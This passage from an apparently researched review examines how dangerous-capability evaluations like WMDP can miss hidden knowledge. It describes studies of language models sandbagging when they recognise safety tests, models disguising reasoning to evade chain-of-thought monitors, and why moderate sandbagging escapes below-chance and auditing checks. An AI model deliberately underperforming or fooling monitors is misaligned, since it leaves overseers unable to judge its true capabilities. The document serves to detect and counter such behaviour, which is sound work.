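The evidence for WMDP is indirect, because Chaudhary didn't test a hazardous-knowledge benchmark and the three models date from 2024. The control also threatens the model, so it isn't neutral. This probably matters little, because the hand-written text made the opposite threat and produced almost the same scores. Some details of the method are unclear. The rewriting model is GPT-4o in the introduction but Claude Opus 4 in the method section. Chaudhary also reports that contexts found on arithmetic worked on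 GSM8K without further optimisation, but the results include separate rounds of search for GSM8K.

### Strategy or obedience

Chaudhary concludes that the models underperformed to protect themselves, not because the text told them to. If a model is only following the text, an evaluator should be able to restore its score by removing the text. If it is protecting itself, it might still underperform without the text, because a long series of questions about pathogens and malware is easy to recognise as a safety test.

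Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, had already objected to this kind of conclusion. They compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes and neglected duller explanations. Van der Weij and colleagues had compared models told to underperform with models told to answer correctly. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the result doesn't rule out a much less worrying explanation, that models tend to follow instructions.

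Chaudhary offers three arguments against obedience as the explanation for the lower scores. One is that the hand-written text also named an accuracy threshold, yet scores hardly moved. But at least some of the optimised texts also set an explicit limit, and did so more forcefully. A model can ignore one instruction and follow another. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on economics questions with ten options stayed at 55% when it was told to underperform deliberately, but fell to 2.4% when it was told to pick the option least likely to be correct. Neither prompt threatened the model or offered it anything.

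Another argument is based on the models' written reasoning. Chaudhary took 2,419 answers by GPT-4o-mini and Llama that were right in the control condition and wrong with the optimised text. In 99.3% of them, a classifier found signs of sandbagging in the reasoning, and swapping in the reasoning from the control condition restored the right answer. The swap is weak evidence, because the control reasoning usually already contained the right answer. It shows that the final multiple-choice answer follows from the reasoning, but not what caused the reasoning.

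The classifier's results are also weak evidence, because Chaudhary's counts imply that it flagged nearly all of the roughly 3,500 answers it examined, including about 1,100 that the models got right. Either the optimised text made the models discuss the evaluation almost every time, or the classifier flags too many answers. Running it on the reasoning from the control condition would help show which is true.

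The remaining argument is that an obedient model would comply equally on easy and hard questions, whereas these models complied less on hard ones. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini showed an intention to underperform but still correctly answered 78% of the questions it had got right in the control condition. But an instruction could also be harder for an obedient model to carry out on harder questions. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama-3-8B changed many of its answers when told to underperform, but it never reliably avoided the right answers, even when the instruction explained how.

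None of the three arguments rules out the possibility that the models were simply obeying the accuracy limit. A better experiment would vary the threat and the limit separately, so that some models received the limit with a trivial reason or none. Summerfield and colleagues suggest this kind of control for scheming research in general. In their example, a model must recommend one dessert after learning that another is better, and wavering would not be a cause for alarm.

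*Propensities Please* (2026) comes closer to isolating the incentive. The experiment used ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note that the task was a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that evaluators would treat high performance as a sign that the model could sabotage research. The note gave the model a reason to score low but did not tell it to, and the model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. This is harder to explain as obedience, although a model might still take the note as a hint about what the evaluator wants. The rate rose to 96% after training on synthetic documents stating that high performance would be penalised. The higher rate shows what a model may do once it believes in the penalty, but the researchers had instilled that belief through training.

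### Reading the reasoning

If a model writes down its plan to underperform, an evaluator can read it. Chaudhary claims in the abstract that models also underperform when their reasoning contains no trace of awareness that they are being tested. The body of the paper hardly supports this, since the classifier found such a trace in all but three of the 2,419 wrong answers.

A keyword search would have missed more deliberate errors than the language-model classifier did. On GSM8K, 21% of GPT-4o-mini's deliberate errors used indirect phrasing that matched none of Chaudhary's 22 keywords, and only the classifier caught them.

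Models can also disguise their reasoning. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, cites a 2025 study in which frontier models evaded monitoring of their reasoning 16% to 36% of the time by inventing false explanations. Under likelihood scoring, the model writes no reasoning, so the evaluator has only its answers to examine.

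### Scores below chance

A model's answers alone can sometimes prove that it knows more than its score suggests. Clinical psychologists detect faked memory loss in the same way. Someone who has truly forgotten will guess and be right about as often as chance predicts, so someone who does much worse than chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

The distance between a score s on n four-option questions and the 25% expected from guessing, in standard errors, is

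z = (s − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n).

The standard error is the typical size of the variation due to luck. With 200 questions it is about 3.1 points, so a score of 15% is about 3.3 standard errors below chance. A model that guessed blindly would score this low less than once in a thousand attempts. A score of 33% is above chance, so this test gives no reason for suspicion, even if the model could have scored 80%.

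The test misses most sandbagging because a model has to sabotage itself heavily to fall below chance. Suppose it knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions, deliberately misses a fraction d of those, and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

s = k(1 − d) + (1 − k)/4.

A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer will score below 25% only if it deliberately misses more than three quarters of the questions it does know, however many that is. A model that knows 70% of the answers would normally score 77.5%. If it deliberately misses half of the questions it knows, it scores 42.5%, which looks like an ordinary result from a weaker model. On the 408 WMDP chemistry questions, a blind guesser has less than a 1% chance of scoring below about 20%. A developer who wanted a reassuring figure would have no reason to push the score that low.

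The results of Chaudhary's search fit this pattern. GPT-4o-mini scored 4.0% on arithmetic, where the published examples have four options. That is almost 12 standard errors below chance. All three models stayed above 25% on MMLU, the benchmark most like WMDP, so the test for below-chance scores would have missed a 40-point fall there.

A score below chance can also have innocent causes. A model that leaves questions unanswered will fall below 25% if the evaluator counts unanswered questions as wrong, as Doshi and Stickland did with their unlearned models. The test should therefore use only valid answers. A model that always picks the same letter will score below chance if that letter is rarely correct. Shuffling the options removes this problem.

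Cacioli ran a pre-registered trial of the test on three small models, with 500 questions in each of four subjects. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the three mostly ignored the instruction, but they scored as low as 2.4% and 3.0% when asked for the least likely option, so they knew enough to avoid right answers. Larger models may follow an instruction to underperform more skilfully, which could make them easier to catch with this test or better at choosing a plausible score.

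### Patterns in the answers

The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction to underperform, but clumsily, giving more than half of its answers as E or F regardless of which answer was right. On physics questions where the right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 points.

An evaluator can detect this by counting letters. Cacioli measured how evenly a model spreads its answers with normalised entropy,

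H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log 10,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to letter i. H is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always gives the same one. In Cacioli's second experiment, Llama's entropy fell from 0.97 to 0.68 under the instruction, while its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. Moving the options to different letters hardly changed the pattern. E took 51% of the answers before the move and 50% after it, so the model was favouring the letter or its position and not what the options contained. Qwen-2.5-7B, which ignored the instruction, showed no change in entropy.

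This check can miss losses caused by vaguer instructions. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, tested six instructions on two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The vaguest lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 38.4% to 29.9%, but its entropy was 0.92, still above Cacioli's preset threshold of 0.90. The score was also far above chance, so the model would have passed both tests despite losing 8.5 points. At the other extreme, an instruction that required two steps of reasoning led the same model to give one letter 99.9% of the time, and it did so just as consistently when it saw no question.

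All this evidence comes from small models that had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. An uneven spread of answer letters would also be harder to spot with WMDP's four options than it is with ten.

A more general check looks for models that miss easy questions and get hard ones right. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, adapt a method that human exam boards use. It estimates the chance that model m gives the rewarded answer to question j as

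P = σ(aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)),

where θₘ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. On a baking exam, a model that answers hard questions about fermentation but doesn't know that yeast makes bread rise would have a very improbable set of answers for any level of ability.

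The researchers tested this with system prompts that made models more cautious than usual on a safety benchmark. When the prompt affected only some questions, the method flagged at least 80% of cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of genuine models. The method works much less well when a model underperforms evenly across questions, because its answers then resemble those of a genuinely different model. An evaluator needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability to detect this kind of underperformance.

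The test used refusals of harmful requests, not knowledge questions, so its accuracy on WMDP is unknown. It would probably suit a mixed exam in which a model underperforms only on the hazardous part. The evaluator would first need question-by-question results from many other models; Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 171 models to set their threshold. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes another statistical test to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, using a series of scores over time. That test is based on a simple theoretical model.

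### An auditing game

These methods have mostly been tested on models that their inventors knew were underperforming. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the testers had to work out which of five models had been trained to underperform; two had, and the other three were honest. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, they had classified one model correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

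The testers suspected all three honest models. One was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. Because it looked larger, they expected more from it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. They also cleared a model that imitated a weaker one on most of the exams, and wrote that it was the only one of the five that should be deployed.

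The testers then had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and finished with correct verdicts on two of the five. Fine-tuning exposed the imitator and made them less suspicious of one honest model. But they withdrew their one earlier correct verdict, and ran out of time to train that model on the task where it was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that this training would have exposed the underperformance.

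Underperformance that comes from a prompt is probably easier to detect. In a practice round, the two sandbagging models were trained on answers from a model told to do badly, rather than on a weaker model's real answers. The testers identified one of them just by reading the transcripts, and they accused no honest model. However, the honest models in that round had no odd habits, whereas in the main game the opposing team had trained some honest models to use double negatives or switch languages.

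### Recovering the lost score

An evaluator who suspects a hidden instruction can also try to undo its effect. Niyigaba and colleagues, whose results on password-locked models appeared earlier, instructed four ordinary open-weight models to underperform. They then tried to recover the models' WMDP scores, again using prefill, five solved questions and fine-tuning.

Their own method adjusts attention heads, which a model uses to relate one part of a text to another. They identified the heads whose activity became least connected with that of related heads under the instruction, and trained small adjustments to only those heads. The figures are percentages of correct answers on WMDP.

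| Model | Told to underperform | Prefill | Five solved questions | Fine-tuning, LoRA | Adjusted heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 28.3 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 48.3 | 63.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.8 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.5 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 57.9 | 62.9 |

Prompting worked well only on Qwen, where either prompt added more than 30 points to the score and beat ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three models, the best gain from a prompt was eight points, and prefill lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by more than 15. That model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a ready-made start to the reply may have interfered.

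The first column also shows that the below-chance test seldom applies, since only Llama's score is clearly below 25%. If each model answered 400 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, Llama's 14.5% is almost five standard errors below chance. Provided Llama gave valid answers, that score alone reveals hidden knowledge. Mistral's 24.8% looks like guessing, but fine-tuning raised it to 54.1%.

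The fine-tuning examples came from MMLU, not WMDP, but they could counteract the instruction because it had lowered MMLU scores too. An instruction aimed only at hazardous questions might remain effective after such training, as selective sandbagging did in Taylor and colleagues' tests.

An evaluator who runs the model from its weights can usually see the system prompt and delete the instruction. A hidden instruction is more dangerous when the evaluator can only prompt the model through the developer's own service. In this experiment, prompting did not recover most of the lost score on three of the four models.

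## When a higher score does not show more knowledge

An optimised prompt can raise a model's WMDP score without revealing any extra knowledge. The prompt may have scored well by chance during the search, or it may exploit the way the questions are written, match errors in the answer key, help the model recall questions it saw in training, or supply the facts itself. Testing on held-out questions reliably detects only the chance result. New questions from the same exam tend to share its patterns of wording and kinds of error, so the other causes can still raise the score.

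### The luck of the best prompt

Suppose an evaluator tries k equally good prompts, each with true accuracy s, on n validation questions. Each prompt's score is s plus some luck, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of

σ = √(s(1 − s) / n).

With a true accuracy of 70% and 100 questions, σ is 4.6 points. The optimiser keeps the prompt with the highest score, which in this case is simply the luckiest. If the luck follows a normal curve φ and is independent between prompts, the chance that all k prompts fall below z standard deviations is Φ(z)ᵏ, where Φ(z) is the chance for one prompt. The expected excess of the best score is then

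E[best score] − s = κₖσ, with κₖ = ∫ z · k φ(z) Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz.

The factor κ is 0 for one prompt, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for 16. The best of 16 prompts would therefore score about 8 points too high, at 78% when the true accuracy is 70%. Trying 100 prompts would raise the excess only to about 11.5 points, while using four times as many questions would halve the excess.

The rough formula from Giummarra and colleagues replaces κ with √(2 ln k). *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) notes that this is accurate only for large k. For the SkillOpt run with 20 prompts, using the exact κ lowers the expected gain from luck from 8.3 points to 6.3, close to the simulated median of 6.2. It also lowers the estimate for 136 WMDP chemistry questions from five points to about four.

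In practice, all the prompts are tested on the same questions, which reduces the excess. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, all 16 scores rise together, so that luck gives no prompt an advantage. Only questions that some prompts get right and others get wrong can separate the scores. If any two equally good prompts disagree in this way on a fraction q of the n questions, the luck specific to each prompt has a standard deviation of √(q / 2n). With q at 10%, this is 2.2 points, and the best of the 16 scores is 4 points too high instead of 8. In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewriting an instruction changed whether the model was right on roughly 3% to 20% of questions.

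Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the highest-scoring prompt's lead is usually real. If true accuracy varies across prompts as much as chance error does, about half of that prompt's lead over the average prompt is real. When Hu and Tang compared prompts on only 16 questions, the real share of the lead ranged from 1% to 51%.

A held-out test set removes this bias because the evaluator has already chosen the prompt. The prompt's luck on the new questions is independent of its luck on the old ones, so it averages zero. The bias returns if anyone uses the test scores to choose a prompt, for example by trying five finalists on the held-out questions and reporting the best.

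Hu and Tang measured the bias in current optimisers by testing the returned prompts on 600 held-out questions. They tested Qwen3.5-4B with prompts written by Qwen3.8-27B. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). The table gives GEPA's average gains in percentage points.

| Starting prompt | Task | Validation questions | Gain on validation | Gain on held-out questions |
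|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Simple | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Simple | GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Already optimised | TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimised | Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Already optimised | TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Already optimised | Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The last four rows, which start from a good prompt, are the most relevant. With 16 validation questions, GEPA appeared to gain 25 points, but the real gains were below five. MIPROv2 had the same problem on a smaller scale. On Banking77 with 16 questions, its prompts appeared to gain 5 points but scored 1.6 points lower than the original prompt.

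The small validation sets distorted GEPA's reported gains more than they harmed its prompts. In longer runs on TREC, the real gains were 18.5 points with 16 validation questions, 20.4 with 64 and 19.0 with 256. An inflated validation score is therefore a reason to retest a prompt rather than discard it.

An evaluator can also simulate how large a gain luck alone would produce. Giummarra and colleagues did this for a GEPA run on HotpotQA and found a median gain from luck of 2.6 points, larger than the actual gain of 1.3. On MATH-500, GEPA gained 6.0 points. Luck produced a gain above 4.9 points in only 5% of simulations, and GEPA's improvement carried over to held-out problems.

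Held-out questions must also be new to the optimiser, and a random split of WMDP may not ensure this, because copies of the same question in the original set could end up on both sides of the split. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) avoided this problem by using a version from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates. Splitting by topic, as *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) does, is stricter, because facts the optimiser learned about one topic cannot help with the test questions.

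### Small test sets

An unbiased score can still be too imprecise to be useful. If an evaluator holds out 208 of WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, a score near 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 208), or 3.0 points. The 95% interval extends about six points either way, which is wider than most gains optimisers have achieved on ordinary models.

Comparing the two prompts question by question is more sensitive. Suppose the optimised prompt corrects 20 of the baseline prompt's answers and spoils 10. The gain is 10/208, or 4.8 points. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 30 changed answers would be as likely to be a correction as a spoiled answer, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10, in either direction, is

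p = 2 × Σ C(30, i) / 2³⁰, summing over i = 20 to 30,

where C(30, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers from 30. This calculation, known as McNemar's exact test, gives a p of about 0.10, so the gain isn't significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. With 21 corrections and nine spoiled answers, it would have been (p ≈ 0.04). The same proportions on all 408 questions would give a p of about 0.02.

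A p-value of 0.10 is a poor reason to ignore the higher score in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The 95% interval for this gain runs from just below zero to almost 10 points, so a large gain is as compatible with the data as no gain. The evaluator should report the interval rather than say the prompt made no difference. Hu and Tang add that the test is valid only for a prompt chosen in advance and tested on new questions. Picking the best of several prompts and then testing it on the same questions makes the p-value too small.

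Scoring a search's first and last prompts on 64 unused questions took little compute and removed the average bias, but individual estimates of the gain were still wrong by about 6 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions, which is most of the chemistry set.

An evaluator can test on every chemistry question once by running two searches. The first search optimises a prompt on one half of the questions and tests it on the other, and the second swaps the halves. The evaluator then averages the two results, but this average describes the search procedure and not any single prompt.

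In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the procedure in this way. They ask what score to expect on new questions if someone repeated the same search with the same budget. Their method, SIREN, takes a fixed shortlist of prompts after the search. It then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them. On MMLU-Pro with 11 open-weight models, they found that this approach could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

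However, SIREN's main settings are poorly suited to elicitation. A prompt that scores 80% gets only about 10% more weight than one that scores 70%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. To avoid under-elicitation, an evaluator needs the strongest prompt's score, and would have to give high-scoring prompts much more weight.

### Guessable questions

Some multiple-choice questions give away the answer in the options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest option would score 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also gave three open models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three models guessing at random would all be right on about 20.

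O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions to make a "Robust" set of 868. They also made an open-answer version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds the text of each of the four answers and adjusts for length:

ŷ = argmax (1/|a|) log p(a | x), with a ranging over the four answers,

where x is the question and |a| is the length of the answer. Chance is still 25%, but the model cannot compare the options. The version leaves out 197 questions that depend on seeing them, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models tested:

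| Model | All questions | Guessable | Robust | Open-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |

Scores on the Robust set were 8 to 10 points lower than on the full question set, and open-answer scores were 20 to 26 points lower for the models shown. The models' ranking can also change. Tulu-3 trails Llama by almost three points on the full set but leads by more than three on the open-answer version.

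These falls probably overstate how much the models exploited careless wording. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or infer that the missing question is about recycling and answer that. The second strategy uses the knowledge the question was meant to test. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both kinds of strategy in the written reasoning of models that saw only the options.

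Other results from O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the guessable questions do measure knowledge of biology. The team trained one model on ordinary data and another on data without documents related to biological threats. The ordinary model scored 73.3% on the guessable questions and 43.2% on the Robust set, while the filtered model scored 49.1% and 34.7%. On both sets, filtering removed about half of the score above chance. If the guessable questions tested only exam technique, filtering should have had little effect on those scores.

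An optimiser could still learn to exploit the wording. Suppose a model knows 70% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest, and so scores 77.5%. If it is prompted to choose the longest option when unsure, and that option is correct 46% of the time, its score rises to 83.8%. GEPA could find such a rule, and the score would also rise on held-out questions because they have the same pattern. Current models may have less to gain from this, since the three that O'Brien and colleagues tested already scored higher than the longest-option rule would, without any advice.

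O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence that optimisation can exploit WMDP's format. They adjusted the numbers inside their models, much as one trains a soft prompt, until the models did well on 32 practice questions. The adjustments worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, even in the filtered models, but not on the open-answer version. The team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for multiple-choice exams. Ordinary further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU had much less effect, raising scores on the Robust set by only about two points.

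The evidence for WMDP's cybersecurity questions is limited. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* examined 28 of them after fine-tuning meant to restore unlearned knowledge. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose, and in one of the other seven.

The evaluator can test for guessing by running both prompts with the questions removed. If the optimised prompt raises this options-only score about as much as the full score, it is probably helping the model guess from the options. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which studies questions about videos, describes a control that takes even less compute, in which a short program picks the longest option, the shortest, or the one that shares the least wording with the others. An evaluator could then check whether the optimised prompt makes the model pick the same option as one of these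 rules more often, especially on questions where the rule gives the wrong answer.

Letter preference needs a different control, shuffling the answer options. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested a small Gemma model that scored 44.0% on WMDP's biology questions with the options in their usual order, but answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly in all 24 possible orders. Requiring a correct answer in every order is very strict. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each order would get all 24 right only 29% of the time, so averaging the score over a few random orders is fairer.

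Shuffling the answer options matters most if the evaluator optimises the prompt on practice questions that a language model wrote. *RippleBench* (2025) generated more than 350,000 questions on topics from WMDP's biology set, and the correct answer was C in 44.1% of them and D in only 8.1%. If a prompt made a model always choose C, the model would score 19 percentage points above chance on these questions.

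Adding answer options also makes a correct guess less likely. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (Ivanov and Volkov, 2025) found that adding options, or asking two questions together, predictably lowered the scores of more capable models on WMDP's biology questions.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

If the answer key is wrong, a prompt can raise the score by making the model's answers worse. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found mathematics keys that treat depreciation at a constant rate as linear, although the value falls by a constant percentage. An optimiser that added "treat depreciation as linear" to the prompt would raise the score on these questions, and on held-out questions whose keys contain the same error.

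Faulty questions are common enough to matter. The same paper flagged suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and manual checks confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The rate across a whole benchmark is much lower. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all 12 models got wrong. In the three examples it prints, the models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key, but no independent clinician has judged which was right. Experts reviewed questions that almost every model missed in *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, and attributed a substantial share of the failures to ambiguous wording or more than one defensible answer.

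Searches found no published audit of WMDP's own answer keys. Checks by at least two experts should have caught many errors, but any that remain matter more as scores rise. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk are close to saturation. On a nearly saturated test, faulty questions make up a larger share of the answers still marked wrong, so further gains depend increasingly on matching the key's mistakes. A specialist can test for this by answering, without seeing the key, the questions whose answers changed from wrong to right under the optimised prompt. There were only 20 such questions in the chemistry example.

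Newer models may also have seen WMDP's questions and answers in training, since the benchmark has been public since March 2024. A prompt that resembles a published copy of the exam could help such a model recall the answers. Holding some questions out of the prompt optimisation doesn't help, because the model may have seen those too. Shuffling the options reveals whether a model has memorised the answer letters, but not whether it has memorised the text of the answers. The best test is a set of new, unpublished questions, like the 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues withheld.

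Leaks don't seem to be the main reason models can guess WMDP's answers. O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 70B because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out. It had the highest options-only score of the three models. When the models in *Test-Time Reasoners* guessed the missing questions on other benchmarks, none of their guesses matched the original question exactly. Neither result measures how much of WMDP a current model has memorised.

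### Knowledge supplied by the prompt

An optimised prompt can contain facts the model lacks, such as the classification conventions that FAPO added. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models, whose training had left out most of the relevant documents, did well when they had the abstract, so their scores depended on the information in the prompt as well as on the model.

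Such a score still matters for safety, because a user could supply the same text. Many AI systems can also search the web and put what they find into their own prompts. A model that scores badly from memory alone may therefore be much more capable in practice.

If somebody else had to provide the facts, there is a case against counting the higher score as the model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. A novice may not be able to reproduce a prompt written by a specialist or a stronger model, and a novice with access to the stronger model would not need the weaker one.

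The weight a score deserves depends on what the model contributes. If the prompt contains a general convention and the model still has to analyse each case, most of the relevant knowledge is probably the model's own. If the prompt contains the answer, the score shows only that the model can extract it from the text. Any added fact invalidates a test of whether unlearning worked, because the test is meant to measure what knowledge remains in the weights.

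The evaluator can separate the two contributions by deleting the factual sentences from the prompt, keeping the advice on method and format, and testing again on held-out questions. The evaluator can also have the model under test write its own prompts. Any facts in them should then come from the model, as long as the optimiser doesn't show it the answer key.

### A sequence of checks

A made-up exam of 1,200 baking questions shows how the checks work together. The evaluator uses 600 questions for the prompt search and holds out the other 600. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

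| Check | Baseline prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation questions | 71 | 81 | 10 |
| Held-out questions | 72 | 78 | 6 |
| Held-out, options only | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Held-out, options shuffled | 72 | 78 | 6 |
| Held-out, open-answer | 48 | 49 | 1 |
| General cookery exam | 80 | 85 | 5 |

The first check is the score on held-out questions, because a gain that disappears there needs no further explanation. Here the gain falls from 10 points to about six, so about four points were luck. Shuffling the options makes no difference, which rules out letter preference. But the options-only score rises almost as much as the full score, while the open-answer score rises by only about one point. The prompt probably leads the model to exploit the options. With 600 questions, each gain is uncertain by about three points either way, so the difference between six points and one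 is fairly convincing, though with 208 questions it could easily be luck.

The cookery exam represents a harmless benchmark run under the same two prompts. The biology sections of MMLU could fill this role for WMDP's biology questions. A similar gain on both exams suggests that the prompt improved how the model answers questions in general, for example by fixing its format or letting it reason. If only the hazardous exam shows a gain, the prompt may contain facts specific to that exam, or it may have overcome something that was suppressing the model's hazardous knowledge, such as refusals or sandbagging. Reading the prompt and removing its facts should help to distinguish these two explanations.

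Finally, the evaluator should repeat the whole search several times with different random seeds and report every result. In Hu and Tang's five GEPA runs on Banking77 with 16 validation questions, the average held-out gain was 1.2 points with a standard error of 1.7. Individual runs therefore typically differed from the average by almost four points, so a single run could have produced a gain of five points or a loss of nearly three.

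## What an elicited score says about danger

A gain that survives these checks shows that a model knows more than its baseline score suggested, but not that it is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Most developers' safety policies call for developers to decide that by comparing test results with named capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

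As Li and colleagues argue, a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, but a high score doesn't show that it is unsafe. Prompt optimisation matters mainly for interpreting low scores, because a better prompt can reveal under-elicitation. Raising a score from 80% to 84% provides almost no evidence about whether the model can plan or whether a user could carry out the plan.

A prompt search therefore matters most for models that score badly, such as small models and those whose developers used data filtering or unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. All four models in Meta's report scored well in biology, so there was no low score for a better prompt to raise. Under-elicitation would matter more for Beam's lower chemistry score, which Reflection considered in its risk rating.

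### Lower bounds and failed searches

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. One successful prompt shows that a model can do a task, however many others failed, but when every prompt has failed, the next might still work. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best prompt. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a new scaffold (software that organises a model's work on a task), the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them given several attempts.

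Luck, guessable options or facts in the prompt can raise a model's score on a multiple-choice exam. Once the evaluator has ruled these out, the held-out score is a lower bound on how well the model can answer questions of that kind. It may not predict performance on real tasks, which don't come from the same question set.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failure to elicit a capability is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model lacks it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how strong the evidence is. Let q₁ be the probability that a search gets a score above the threshold if the model has the capability, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model lacks it. When n independent searches all fail, the odds that the model has the capability are multiplied by

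Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the model has the capability, and a model without it would still pass 5% of the time (q₀). If the search would find a real capability 90% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 10%. If the search would find it only 25% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%.

The best guide to q₁ comes from models whose true ability is known. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, two fixed prompting methods recovered most of the lost score on only one of four models told to underperform, though an optimiser might do better. Repeating a search adds less evidence than the formula implies, because runs of the same optimiser on the same model tend to fail for the same reason and so aren't independent.

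The value of q₀ also matters. If a search can push almost any model over the threshold, for example by finding prompts that help it exploit badly written options, success doesn't distinguish a knowledgeable model from an ignorant one. Kaur shows that a failed search provides no evidence when q₁ and q₀ are equal, even if both are 90%.

### Attackers and unexpected inputs

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how much a person could get out of a model by prompting it, modifying it or building software around it. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might perform if something in its inputs after release unlocks behaviour the evaluation missed.

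For the first purpose, testers stand in for attackers, and the argument works if the testers are at least as skilled and well resourced. Prompt optimisation suits this quite well, because the software is public and testers can run whatever an attacker could. However, the argument also assumes that conditions stay the same, and someone may publish a better optimiser next year. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation with the new method and add safeguards if necessary. Developers cannot withdraw weights they have released, so the assumption is much less safe for open-weight models.

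The second purpose, which involves no attacker, is to detect whether a model underperforms when its input looks like a safety test but performs normally in ordinary use. A prompt search is poorly suited to this because every prompt it tries ends with an exam question, which may be enough to mark the input as a test. Fine-tuning is a stronger method, but Taylor and colleagues found that it works only if the model also underperforms on the training questions.

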